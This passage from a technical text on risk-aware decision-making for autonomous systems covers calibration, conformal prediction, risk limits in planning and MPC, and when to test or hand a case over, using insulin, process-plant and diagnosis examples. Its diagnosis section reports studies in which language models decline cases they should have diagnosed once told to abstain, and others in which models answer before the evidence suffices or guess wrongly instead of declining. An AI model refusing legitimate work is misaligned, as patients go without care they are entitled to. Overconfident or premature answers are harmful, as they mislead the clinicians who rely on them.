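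BEACON's developers anticipated the problem and tested for it before deployment, but found only a minor effect. Their test excluded time points with missing blood pressure or lactate measurements, which are the cases in which the data go stale. Without new measurements, BEACON's confidence that the patient was safe rose, whereas a Bayes filter would run only its predict step and its uncertainty about lactate would normally grow with time.

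A missing test is reassuring only if someone who could have ordered it looked at the patient and decided not to. If an autonomous system takes over the ordering, the pattern it learned from clinicians' orders no longer holds. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls this kind of change "clinical presence shift". The patients and their illnesses stay the same, but what gets recorded changes, and a model trained under the old practice may fail. A test may also be missing only because another clinic holds the result, which is one reason people disagree about which records an AI prescriber must see.

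### Calibration, overall and where it matters

An estimator is *calibrated* if events it gives a 10% probability happen 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, engineers group past cases by estimated probability and compare each group's average probability with how often the events happened.

A good overall result can hide a large error in a small group. Noori and colleagues also logged a model that predicts which patients will miss appointments at a New York health system. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of its 2.9 million predictions. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of these appointments, but they missed 58.5%. An error of 27 percentage points in a group this small shifts the overall average by only 0.02 points. An average can hide an error about a rare and dangerous state in the same way. Engineers should therefore check calibration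 separately for startups, patients who are fasting, and readings near a dangerous limit.

A well-calibrated estimator can still be useless. If the level is high 2% of the time, an estimator that always gives a probability of 2% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish high cases from the rest. A second check is to take the cases that turned out to be dangerous and look at the probability the estimator gave beforehand. Noori and colleagues did this in their lactate analysis.

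Both checks need the true state from a source other than the sensor under test, such as a blood sample or the glass gauge on the vessel. They also need samples from cases the system did not flag. If the technician reads the gauge only when the controller requests a reading, nobody will find the high levels that the controller classified as normal.

Very small probabilities are hard to confirm. With 95% confidence, n independent checks that find no high level rule out only frequencies above about 3/n. Supporting the 0.21% figure would take about 1,400 checks with no high level, and 0.0024% would take about 126,000. In practice, a figure that small is based on assuming that readings are independent rather than on data.

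### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns the output of an estimator of any quality into a set that contains the true value at a chosen rate. Suppose the insulin team has 99 sensor readings that were not used to build the estimator, each paired with a blood test taken at the same time. They sort the 99 errors by size, ignoring the sign. For 90% coverage, they take the 90th smallest, say 18 mg/dL. When the system then estimates 85 mg/dL, it reports a range of 67 to 103. That range includes values below 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar, so the system cannot rule out a low.

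The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old cases and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors. The guarantee holds for any error distribution and any estimator, although a bad estimator produces wide ranges.

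With n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, the cutoff is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up. If this rank exceeds n, the only valid range is infinitely wide. A finite range with 99% coverage therefore needs at least 99 cases, and one with 99.9% coverage needs at least 999.

The promised 90% is an average in two ways. First, *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) points out that it averages over the calibration sets the team might have drawn, while a team usually has one set and uses it for every later prediction. With 99 calibration cases, a team's actual coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Second, the guarantee averages over easy and hard cases. If 2% of cases are dangerous, the ranges could miss the truth in all of them and still cover 90% overall. The team can calibrate on dangerous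 cases alone, but it would need at least 99 of them for 99% coverage of those cases.

### When the system changes its own data

A system that acts on its estimates can break exchangeability through its own actions. Suppose nurses set the insulin doses while the team collected its 99 pairs. The system then takes over and keeps blood sugar closer to the low end, where the sensor is less accurate. The sensor and the patients are the same, but large errors are now more common, so the old cutoff covers fewer than 90% of cases.

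*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs a simple system in which the controller's model has the direction of the controller's effect backward. Under a gentle original controller, the system is always safe, and the calculated error bound holds in 90% of runs. A new controller then uses that bound as a safety margin. To respect the margin, it pushes hard in the direction that its model wrongly treats as safe. The bound then fails in every run, and every run ends up unsafe. Few real models are this wrong, but the mechanism is general. The margin determines how the controller acts and therefore which states the system visits, and the errors that the margin has to cover depend on those states.

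Scarbro and colleagues face the same problem with their taxiing aircraft. They use conformal sets to build a *shield*, which decides which actions to block, but their calibration data were not collected while the shielded system was running. They suggest collecting new data with the shield running and repeating the process, and leave the guarantee for the shielded system to future work.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a method for repeated recalibration in which, under their assumptions, each new controller keeps its guarantee. They hold the controller fixed for an episode, collect new errors, and choose the next margin to cover those errors plus an allowance for how much changing the controller could increase them. The allowance can grow exponentially with the length of a run, so the margin may be too cautious to use for long runs. Binny and Dixit use a similar loop for vehicles that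 react to one another. The process settles if each change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next, and in simulations with two and three vehicles it raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) shows that strong feedback can make it impossible to guarantee coverage, meaning that predicted ranges contain the true outcome at the intended rate. The paper studies a predictor that its owners retrain until it stops changing. A number L measures how strongly the data shift when the predictor changes. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every environment with that L unless it sometimes returns a useless range that includes every possible outcome. Below 1, the amount of data required grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9. In a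 test based on real credit records with simulated reactions by borrowers, the coverage of ordinary conformal ranges fell well below the intended 90%. Retraining with fresh calibration data kept coverage close to 90% but widened the ranges. The impossibility result applies to guarantees that must hold in every environment with a given L, so engineers who know more about their plant may do better. But if L is high, collecting more data will not help, and they have to weaken the feedback, for instance by limiting how far each update can change the system's behavior.

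Reweighting old data can replace some new data collection. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a policy known to be safe and gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often. These weights can be calculated because each policy's probability of choosing each action is known. Picking the boldest policy with an acceptable estimated risk would favor policies whose risk the data happen to understate. The method therefore moves gradually from the safe policy toward the new one and stops before the first policy whose estimated risk is too high. It assumes that the environment stays the same. If the system keeps learning while it runs, each case also depends on earlier ones, and *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that weighting cases one at a time does not account for that dependence.

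## Setting a risk limit and planning within it

Even a perfectly calibrated belief does not determine how much risk the controller may take. Someone has to set a limit, and when outcomes are random there are several ways to express one. The same decision can be acceptable under some of them but not others.

Suppose a patient's blood sugar is high and the insulin system must choose between two doses. Action A is a full correction. It has a 95% chance of a cost of 1 and a 5% chance of causing severely low blood sugar, which has a cost of 40. Action B is a smaller dose that leaves the blood sugar high for a few hours and always has a cost of 4. The table applies four kinds of limit to this invented example, where X is the cost of the chosen action.

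| Requirement | Formula | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cause a severe low | P(severe low) = 0 | Fails (5%) | Passes (0%) |
| Chance constraint | P(severe low) ≤ 1% | Fails (5%) | Passes (0%) |
| Limit on expected cost | E[X] ≤ 5 | Passes (2.95) | Passes (4) |
| Limit on CVaR | CVaR₁₀%(X) ≤ 5 | Fails (20.5) | Passes (4) |

### What each form permits

A rule that completely forbids a bad outcome suits hazards that a designer can physically remove, for example by fitting a reservoir too small to hold a fatal dose. For other hazards, the rule may leave the controller with no permitted action. *From Data to Predictive Control* (2024), a paper on controlling noisy linear systems, notes that no controller is guaranteed to stay within its limits under Gaussian noise, because such noise can be arbitrarily large.

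A *chance constraint* caps the probability of harm without accounting for its severity. If a better sensor cut the probability of a severe low from 5% to 0.9%, action A would satisfy the constraint, even if the loss from each low were 40,000 instead of 40.

A limit on *expected cost* accounts for severity, but it lets frequent small savings offset rare disasters. Action A's expected cost is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.95, which is lower than B's, so a planner that minimizes expected cost picks A. If the limit were 3 instead of 5, the rule would permit A and forbid B.

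*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, use this formula:

CVaR_α(X) = min over w of { w + E[max(X − w, 0)] / α }

For action A with α = 10%, the minimum is at w = 1, and the result is 1 + (0.05 × 39) / 0.1 = 20.5. A direct count gives the same figure, since the worst 10% of cases consists of the 5% that cost 40 and another 5% that cost 1. The common shortcut of averaging the costs above a cutoff would wrongly give 40 here, because it is correct only when costs vary continuously.

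The choice of α matters as much as the limit. At α = 100%, CVaR is the expected cost, and at 5% or below, action A has a CVaR of 40. A has a lower CVaR than B only if α is above 65%. A limit on CVaR also implies a chance constraint. If the worst 10% of cases cost 5 on average, at most 10% of cases can cost more than 5.

### Limits per step and per mission

Small risks accumulate over many steps. If each step carries an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A pump that adjusts its rate every five minutes takes 1,000 steps in three and a half days. To keep the total risk over those steps at 1%, each step could carry a risk of only about one in 100,000.

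That calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If one hidden fault caused every failure, so that a run had either no failures or a failure at every step, the total risk would be just 0.1%. If no run could contain more than one failure, it would be 100%. Engineers who don't know how failures are related can divide the total risk limit among the steps. If each of a thousand steps has a risk of 0.001%, the total risk is at most 1%, however the failures are related.

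The alternative is to limit the risk of a whole *mission*, such as a plant startup or a hospital stay. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) writes this as

P( Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ

where c is the cost of each step, d is the budget for the run and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. A mission limit lets the controller accept more risk in the steps where it gains most, but the controller could also spend the whole allowance on one reckless decision. A limit per step prevents this, but lets the total grow with the length of the mission. A designer can impose both. With a mission budget, the best action also depends on how much the controller has already spent, so the paper lets the policy take account of the run so far as well as the current state.

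The discount factor γ can hide how risk accumulates over time. With γ = 0.99, a risk of 0.1% per step forever adds up to only 0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.1, although the true probability of disaster approaches 100% over time. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) deliberately discounts violations because emphasizing the near term ensures that the controller can always find a permitted plan, even if disturbances are unbounded. Discounting is reasonable when violations affect comfort or product quality, but it is a poor choice when they could cause an explosion.

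### Limits that hold only on average

Suppose the insulin system must keep dangerous blood sugar lows below 1% of doses. These lows follow 0.2% of ordinary doses but 30% of doses to fasting patients, who receive 2% of all doses. The overall rate is about 0.8%, so the system meets its limit, even though it could have identified the fasting patients from their records before giving them doses with a 30% chance of serious harm.

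The standard planning model permits this. A *constrained POMDP*, as Jamgochian (2024), in *Planning Under Uncertainty in Safety-Critical Systems*, defines it, adds a cost function C and a budget ĉ to the ordinary POMDP. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that satisfies

E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ĉ

It calculates this expectation from the initial belief, averaging over everything the system might later observe. High costs after one observation are therefore acceptable if low costs after the others offset them.

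*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a rover that must pass through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of containing rocks, which would cause wheel damage with a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5. A terrain sensor is right 80% of the time, so the expected cost of tunnel A is 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "clear" one. The average is 5, which meets the limit, so the best policy sends the rover into tunnel A even after a "rocky" reading, when the safe tunnel is still available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

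Their remedy is to apply the limit again at every belief the system may reach. The controller keeps a remaining budget d, subtracts the expected cost of each action, and divides by γ to convert the result into the next step's units:

dₜ₊₁ = (dₜ − C(bₜ, aₜ)) / γ

The expected cost of the rest of the plan must never exceed d. After a "rocky" reading, the rover still has a budget of 5 and tunnel A has an expected cost of 8, so the planner excludes it. After a "clear" reading, the planner permits tunnel A, but the rover will still hit rocks one time in five, because d limits the expected cost and not the cost of each outcome.

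In six simulated problems, an established planner for constrained POMDPs overran the remaining budget in 36% to 75% of runs, and the new planner never did. The new planner earned less reward, but the difference varied widely, with 11.77 instead of 11.98 in one problem and 6.61 instead of 10.78 in another. Ho and colleagues also let the established planner recompute its plan at every step, which reduced overruns in five of the problems but eliminated them in only one.

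Averaging also means that the best policy for a constrained POMDP may choose actions at random, as Jamgochian points out. If a risky action has an expected cost of 8, a safe one has an expected cost of 2 and the limit is 5, choosing between them by coin toss meets the limit exactly and earns more reward than always taking the safe one. A hospital would struggle to defend deciding by coin toss which patients get the riskier dose. Ho and colleagues prove that when limits apply at every belief, at least one best policy does not randomize, provided that some policy can meet the limits.

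### Searching ahead for safe actions

A common way to plan within a budget is to put a price λ on cost:

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of { V_R(π) − λ (V_C(π) − ĉ) }

V_R and V_C are the expected total reward and cost of policy π. The planner raises the penalty weight on cost when the plan's expected cost is above the limit and lowers it when it is below. For large problems, the planner adjusts this weight while building a search tree, which branches from the current belief into possible actions, then into the observations that might follow, and so on. The tree covers only situations the system could reach from its current one. But the plan is guaranteed to stay within the limit only once the weight and the search have both converged, and a controller may have to act before then.

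*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) avoids the wait by removing unsafe actions as the tree grows. Whenever the search adds a new belief, the planner checks that the probability of being in a safe state is at least a chosen level, such as 80%, and deletes the action that led there if it isn't. It also removes the deleted branch from the averages used to estimate the values of earlier actions. Whenever the search stops, every action left in the tree has passed the check. Unlike a filter placed around a finished policy, this planner can choose early actions that keep good, safe options open later.

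Zhitnikov and Indelman prove that one version of their method converges to the best policy that meets the constraint, and that the probability of a sizable error falls exponentially as the search continues. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the search can sample actions close to the best one. It does not account for the randomness of the particle filter that updates the belief.

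They compared the method with a penalty-based planner in simulations. In one, a robot had to find its position near a cliff and a pit, with only 15 passes through the search tree per decision. The penalty-based planner collided in 16 of 70 runs and the new one in none, although the new one earned a lower average reward (−115 against −76). In another, a robot vacuum cleaner had to cross a room with a forbidden area. Neither planner collided, but the penalty-based one stayed so far from the forbidden area that it never reached the goal.

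The planner checks each belief twice, before and after the simulated observation. The belief before an observation is the average of the beliefs that could follow it. If that average falls below the required level, at least one possible observation must lead to a belief that also falls below it, even if the search has not sampled that observation. In a task where a robot had to push a puck into a goal without touching the edges, with a required level of 70%, 14 of 20 runs were safe with the extra check and 6 of 20 without it.

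Even so, limiting the risk at each belief does not cap the risk of the whole mission. In a navigation test that required 80% safety at each belief, only about 60% of whole runs were free of collisions. This didn't breach the guarantee, which is much weaker than it may sound. If a run had twenty independent steps, each 80% safe, only about 1% of runs would be safe.

### Making the planner pessimistic about the hidden state

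Pariente and Indelman keep the same search but, at each step, replace the expected cost over the belief with the CVaR. Suppose the vessel controller assigns a probability of 0.1% to a high level. Filling costs 500 on average if the level is high and nothing otherwise, while pausing to check always costs 1. The expected cost of filling is 0.5, so an ordinary planner keeps filling. With α = 10%, the CVaR of filling is 5, so their planner pauses. When the dangerous states have a total probability below α and the others cost nothing, using CVaR has the same effect as multiplying the penalty for danger by 1/α.

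Other researchers have applied CVaR to the total cost of a run, which addresses the risk of a bad run directly but requires the planner to track the whole distribution of totals. Others apply it at each step to the value of the next belief. Errors can then grow by a factor of 1/α per step, or ten billion over ten steps when α = 10%. Pariente and Indelman's bound on the error from using particles includes the factor 1/α only once, and their bound on the error from sampling future beliefs does not depend on α.

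They tested the idea in four simulated tasks, with 500 runs per planner. In a pursuit game, entering a danger zone brought a reward of 10 with probability 90% and a loss of 90 with probability 10%. These average to zero, so planning by expected cost did not discourage entering the zones. One planner that used expected cost spent 4.03 steps per run in them, compared with 0.04 when it used CVaR. In a pushing task, collisions fell from about 2.8 per run to 1.7, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from about two-thirds to about a third or less, depending on the planner. A method that applies CVaR to future beliefs did better in one of the tasks, with 0.31 obstacle hits per run compared with 0.45.

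This planner minimizes a measure of risk but does not enforce a limit. Pariente and Indelman also acknowledge that CVaR at each step may understate the risk of a whole run when costs are correlated over time. A stuck level transmitter would correlate costs in this way because it endangers every step until someone notices.

Zhitnikov and Indelman represented each belief with 500 particles, and Pariente and Indelman used 200, fewer than their own theory requires. As with any particle filter, both planners can therefore miss a rare dangerous state and calculate a risk of zero.

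*Safe Multi-objective Planning with a Posteriori Preferences* (Eastwood, Alexander and Kelly, 2016) shows how a planner that relies on simulations can miss a rare danger. A simulated robot crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a one-in-a-million chance of slipping near the edge. The acceptable risk of a fall is one in 100 million. When the planner ran 100,000 simulations, they were unlikely to include even one slip, and it chose the short path along the edge. When Eastwood and colleagues added a separate risk model that calculates the probability of a fall directly, the planner kept one square away from the edge.

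### Model predictive control with tightened limits

Process plants often use *model predictive control* (MPC). At each step, the controller uses a model to predict how the plant will respond over a fixed number of future steps. It finds the best sequence of actions, applies the first one, and repeats the calculation with the latest measurements. *Stochastic* MPC adds chance constraints, for example that the liquid level in a vessel must stay below 10 meters with at least 99% probability.

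The usual method is to plan a single predicted path and keep it some distance from the real limit. Suppose disturbances make the level vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.4 meters, and the controller's estimate of the current level has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 meters. The combined standard deviation is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 meters. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the predicted level must stay below 10 − 2.33 × 0.5, or about 8.84 meters. Ignoring the estimation error would raise this limit to 9.07 meters, and the true level could then exceed 10 meters about 3% of the time, three times the permitted rate.

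*Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) points out that keeping the estimated state within the limits does not guarantee that the true state stays within them. Its method tightens the limits by the worst possible estimation error, which works only if that error has a known bound. When the error has no known bound, *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) relates the probability that the true state leaves the safe region to the probability that a Kalman filter's estimate does.

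Margins are easier to calculate for linear systems. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) separates the estimation error from the gap between the estimate and the planned path. Under its feedback rule, neither depends on which path the controller plans, so changing the plan doesn't change the margins. Its guarantee covers the whole run jointly, which keeps risk from accumulating as it does with separate limits for each step. In a nonlinear plant, such as a tower whose contents may start to boil, the size of the errors can depend on the plan, so changing the plan can change the margins.

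The margin also depends on what engineers know about the noise. The 2018 method with discounted constraints requires only the mean and variance of the disturbances. But many distributions share a mean and variance, and some have much heavier tails than a Gaussian. Guaranteeing 99% for all of them requires a margin of √99, or about 9.95 standard deviations, instead of 2.33. In the example, the predicted level would have to stay below about 5 meters, leaving half the vessel unused. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Optimized Feedback Gain* (2024) replaces the chance constraint with a limit on CVaR that must hold for every distribution in a chosen set, so engineers can exclude distributions they consider unrealistic.

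Engineers can also set the margin from recorded prediction errors, as *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) does for robots. Its guarantee is an average over the planning problems the robot may face, so the robot could still fail often at one recognizable kind of problem, much as the insulin system did with fasting patients.

A controller that tightens its limits may eventually have no plan that satisfies them. Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues (2015), in *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, study how to prevent this through *recursive feasibility*, which means that a controller with a permitted plan now will still have one at the next step. Any permitted plan is enough, but it is simpler to require that one particular plan, known in advance, remains permitted. This simpler requirement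 rules out more starting states. Their method lets the designer accept more starting states in return for weaker performance guarantees. The controller still needs a fallback for disturbances larger than the design allows for.

### Who sets the limit

Plant records can show how often an action causes harm, but they can't determine how much harm is acceptable in return for a benefit. Whoever decides that should first see what different limits would cost. Zhitnikov and Indelman's puck-pushing test gives an example, with 20 runs at each setting:

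| Required safety level at each belief | Runs without a collision | Runs where the puck reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 85% |
| 70% | 70% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Raising the requirement from 30% to 70% made the robot much safer with little downside, but requiring certainty made the task impossible. The first two columns match only by coincidence, since the requirement applied to each belief and the results are for whole runs.

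In the United Kingdom, safety engineers must reduce risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Eastwood and colleagues build this principle into a planner. It first finds a set of plans that meet a hard limit on risk. Then it starts from the safest plan and accepts a riskier one only if the extra safety would cost too much. As an illustration, they suggest that spending more than £5 million per life saved might be disproportionate.

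Suppose the safest plan has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and another plan has a three-in-a-million chance but costs £100 less. Choosing the safest plan means spending an extra £100 to avoid 0.000002 expected deaths, or £50 million per life saved, so the system may take the cheaper plan. If the cheaper plan saved only £5, the figure would be £2.5 million and the system would have to keep the safest plan. These decisions depend on accurate risk estimates. If the cheaper plan saved £100 but its true risk were 30 in a million, the safest plan would cost about £3.4 million per life saved, and the system would have been wrong to take the cheaper one.

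Another possible standard requires the system to do no worse than the people who do the job now. This ties the limit to risks that people already run and avoids holding a machine to a standard that no clinician meets. But current practice may be unacceptable. For example, a controller that overfilled the Texas City tower as often as the crews did would have met this standard.

The comparison also has to cover similar cases. If nurses keep the difficult patients and the insulin system gets the rest, its record will look better than theirs even if it is no safer. Engineers should also compare results separately for high-risk groups, such as fasting patients. A system that already outperforms the nurses may still not meet ALARP. If a cheap second sensor would prevent half of the remaining lows, the system's developers would have to add it.

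## Deciding when to act, test further or hand over

A system that has a belief and a risk limit can act at once, make another observation or pass the case to a person. The *value of information* is how much an observation would reduce the expected loss from the decision that follows. An observation has no value if it cannot change the decision, and it is worth making only if its value exceeds the loss from making it.

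### Thresholds for testing

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p. Missing the disease costs 95, and treating a healthy patient costs 5. A test costs 0.5 and gives the right answer for 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). The options have these expected losses:

- Do nothing: 95p
- Treat without testing: 5(1 − p)
- Test, and treat only if the result is positive: 0.5 + 0.1 × 95p + 0.1 × 5(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

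Without the test, treating is better than doing nothing when 5(1 − p) < 95p, which means p is above 5%. If the test is available, testing is better than doing nothing when 1 + 9p < 95p, which means p is above 1/86, or about 1.2%. It is better than treating immediately when 1 + 9p < 5(1 − p), which means p is below 4/14, or about 28.6%.

The test is most valuable at a probability of 5%, where treating and doing nothing each have an expected loss of 4.75. Testing reduces this to 1.45, including 0.5 for the test itself. If the loss from the test itself were more than 3.8, it would not be worth using at any probability. That loss should include pain, delay and the risk of injury as well as the bill.

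According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the treatment threshold in 1975. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* dates the choice between doing nothing, testing and treating to 1980. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* gives formulas for the thresholds when a test costs nothing. With the numbers above, the thresholds are 0.6% and 32.1%. Outside that range, the test result can't change the decision. If the probability of disease is 40%, for example, a negative result lowers it to about 7%, which is still high enough to treat.

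The thresholds depend on whose losses are used to calculate them. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out in *The threshold model revisited* that the original model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values and preferences. Doubling the loss a patient assigns to needless treatment raises the treatment threshold without a test from 5% to 9.5%.

The calculation also assumes that only one test is possible. If the system can repeat the test and the errors are independent, testing becomes the best choice for probabilities from about 0.8% to 67%. At 50%, treating immediately has an expected loss of 2.5 and a single test has one of 5.5, so a planner that looks only one test ahead would treat. Treating after any positive result and stopping only after two negatives lowers the expected loss to 1.7. But if the same fault would mislead both tests, as with a stuck sensor, the second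 test adds no information.

When several tests are available, their order matters too. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) considers a simplified case in which each test confirms or excludes one disease with certainty. The average cost is lowest when tests are done in descending order of the disease's probability divided by the test's cost. A test costing 1 for a disease with a 10% probability therefore comes before a test costing 10 for one with a 30% probability. The rule does not account for urgency, so it could put the test for a fatal disease after the test for a harmless one.

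### Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested how well doctors and AI systems choose what to find out. The diagnostician starts with a few-sentence summary of one of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file releases only the findings that the diagnostician requests. If the file has no result for a test, the model invents a plausible one, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong choice. Each visit for questions costs $300, and test prices come from a US health system.

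In Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks the others' work.

| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
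| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians worked on only the 56 newest cases, but the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set.

Much of MAI-DxO's saving came from asking questions before ordering tests. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. Used alone, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitizer, confirmed the answer with a blood test and spent $795. However, *CDPR* (2026) found that panels of deliberating models tended to order extra confirmatory tests, and that a single small model trained to choose tests was cheaper and more accurate on average.

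The benchmark leaves out much of what a safe decision requires. It counts only financial costs, so a biopsy that could cause bleeding is scored the same as a scan with the same price, and waiting for a result adds nothing to the total. Every patient has a disease, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people. Accuracy also gives every wrong diagnosis the same weight, whereas the test thresholds above assume one error is 19 times worse than the other.

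The physicians were all generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists, and they could not use search engines, language models or other outside resources. An updated version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that physicians scored 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and web searches, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. Access to references therefore explains part of the gap but not most of it. On a set of emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. These results come from simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they do not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

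### Right answers on too little evidence

By late 2026, the best language models usually reached the right diagnosis in simulated consultations but often skipped necessary steps or stopped too soon. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li et al., 2026) tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians. Each model had to question a simulated patient, order the right examinations and record a diagnosis within 32 turns. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but met all the requirements in only 29.4%, the highest share of any model. The main weakness was ordering examinations and taking other required actions. It completed all of these in 44.1% of cases.

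This standard is strict because a single omission fails the case. The median case requires four questions and five actions. If a model had a 90% chance of completing each one, independently of the others, it would complete all nine only 39% of the time. But a missed question can matter even when the diagnosis is right, for instance if the answer would have revealed an allergy to the usual drug.

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) revealed 1,050 cases one finding at a time to nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families. The models could wait or choose among ten diagnoses. Seven were tested with extended reasoning both on and off. With it on, they answered before the evidence was sufficient in at least 94% of cases; with it off, the rate ranged from 25% to 99%. When the researchers held back premature answers until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy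 on those cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. The exact rates depend on the judgment of three other language models, which decided what counted as sufficient evidence.

Reordering the early findings changed 29% to 53% of outcomes. A Bayes filter's final belief about an unchanging disease does not depend on the order of the evidence. The models' beliefs were similar once they had the same evidence, which suggests that the problem lay largely in the rule for stopping. Feng and colleagues therefore had one component propose a diagnosis and another check the cited evidence before releasing the diagnosis. This raised accuracy by 12 to 51 points in the five models they tried.

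Telling a model to be careful is less effective. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama et al., 2026) gave nine models psychiatric notes from a Romanian hospital and told them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Most still diagnosed over 60% of the cases where psychiatrists had judged the evidence insufficient. Instructions to abstain or ask for more information reduced premature diagnoses, but also led the models to decline more cases they should have diagnosed.

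### Abstaining and handing over

Handing over is another option with an expected loss, which includes the clinician's time, any harm while the patient waits and the clinician's own mistakes. Suppose this comes to 2 in the disease example, whatever the probability of disease, and that the system can run the test only once. The best choices are then:

| Probability of disease | Best option |
|---|---|
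| Below 1.2% | Do nothing |
| 1.2% to 11.1% | Test |
| 11.1% to 60% | Hand over |
| Above 60% | Treat |

If handing over cost more than about 3.6, it would never be the best option.

A system can follow such a table only if it recognizes what it does not know, and leading models differ greatly in this. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

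These rates are percentages of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest is wrong on 5.9% of all questions. One that answers 50% correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest is wrong on only 2%, but it leaves 48% unanswered for someone else to handle. The questions test factual knowledge, so the figures do not measure how often a model would refer a patient it should not treat.

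### Retinopathy screening and the unreadable image

In medicine, autonomous systems that can decline to judge have their longest record in screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff photographed each retina, and the software reported either whether the patient had more than mild disease or that the images were too poor to judge. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. The trial led the US Food and Drug Administration to authorize IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had authorized in any field.

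Of the 852 participants with a reference diagnosis, 33 (4%) had images that the software judged unreadable, and 10 of them had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would reduce the raw sensitivity from 87.4% to 83.2%, while counting them as detected because the clinic referred them would raise it to 88.0%. The unreadable rate was low partly because staff could retake photographs and use drops to widen participants' pupils, which 23.6% needed.

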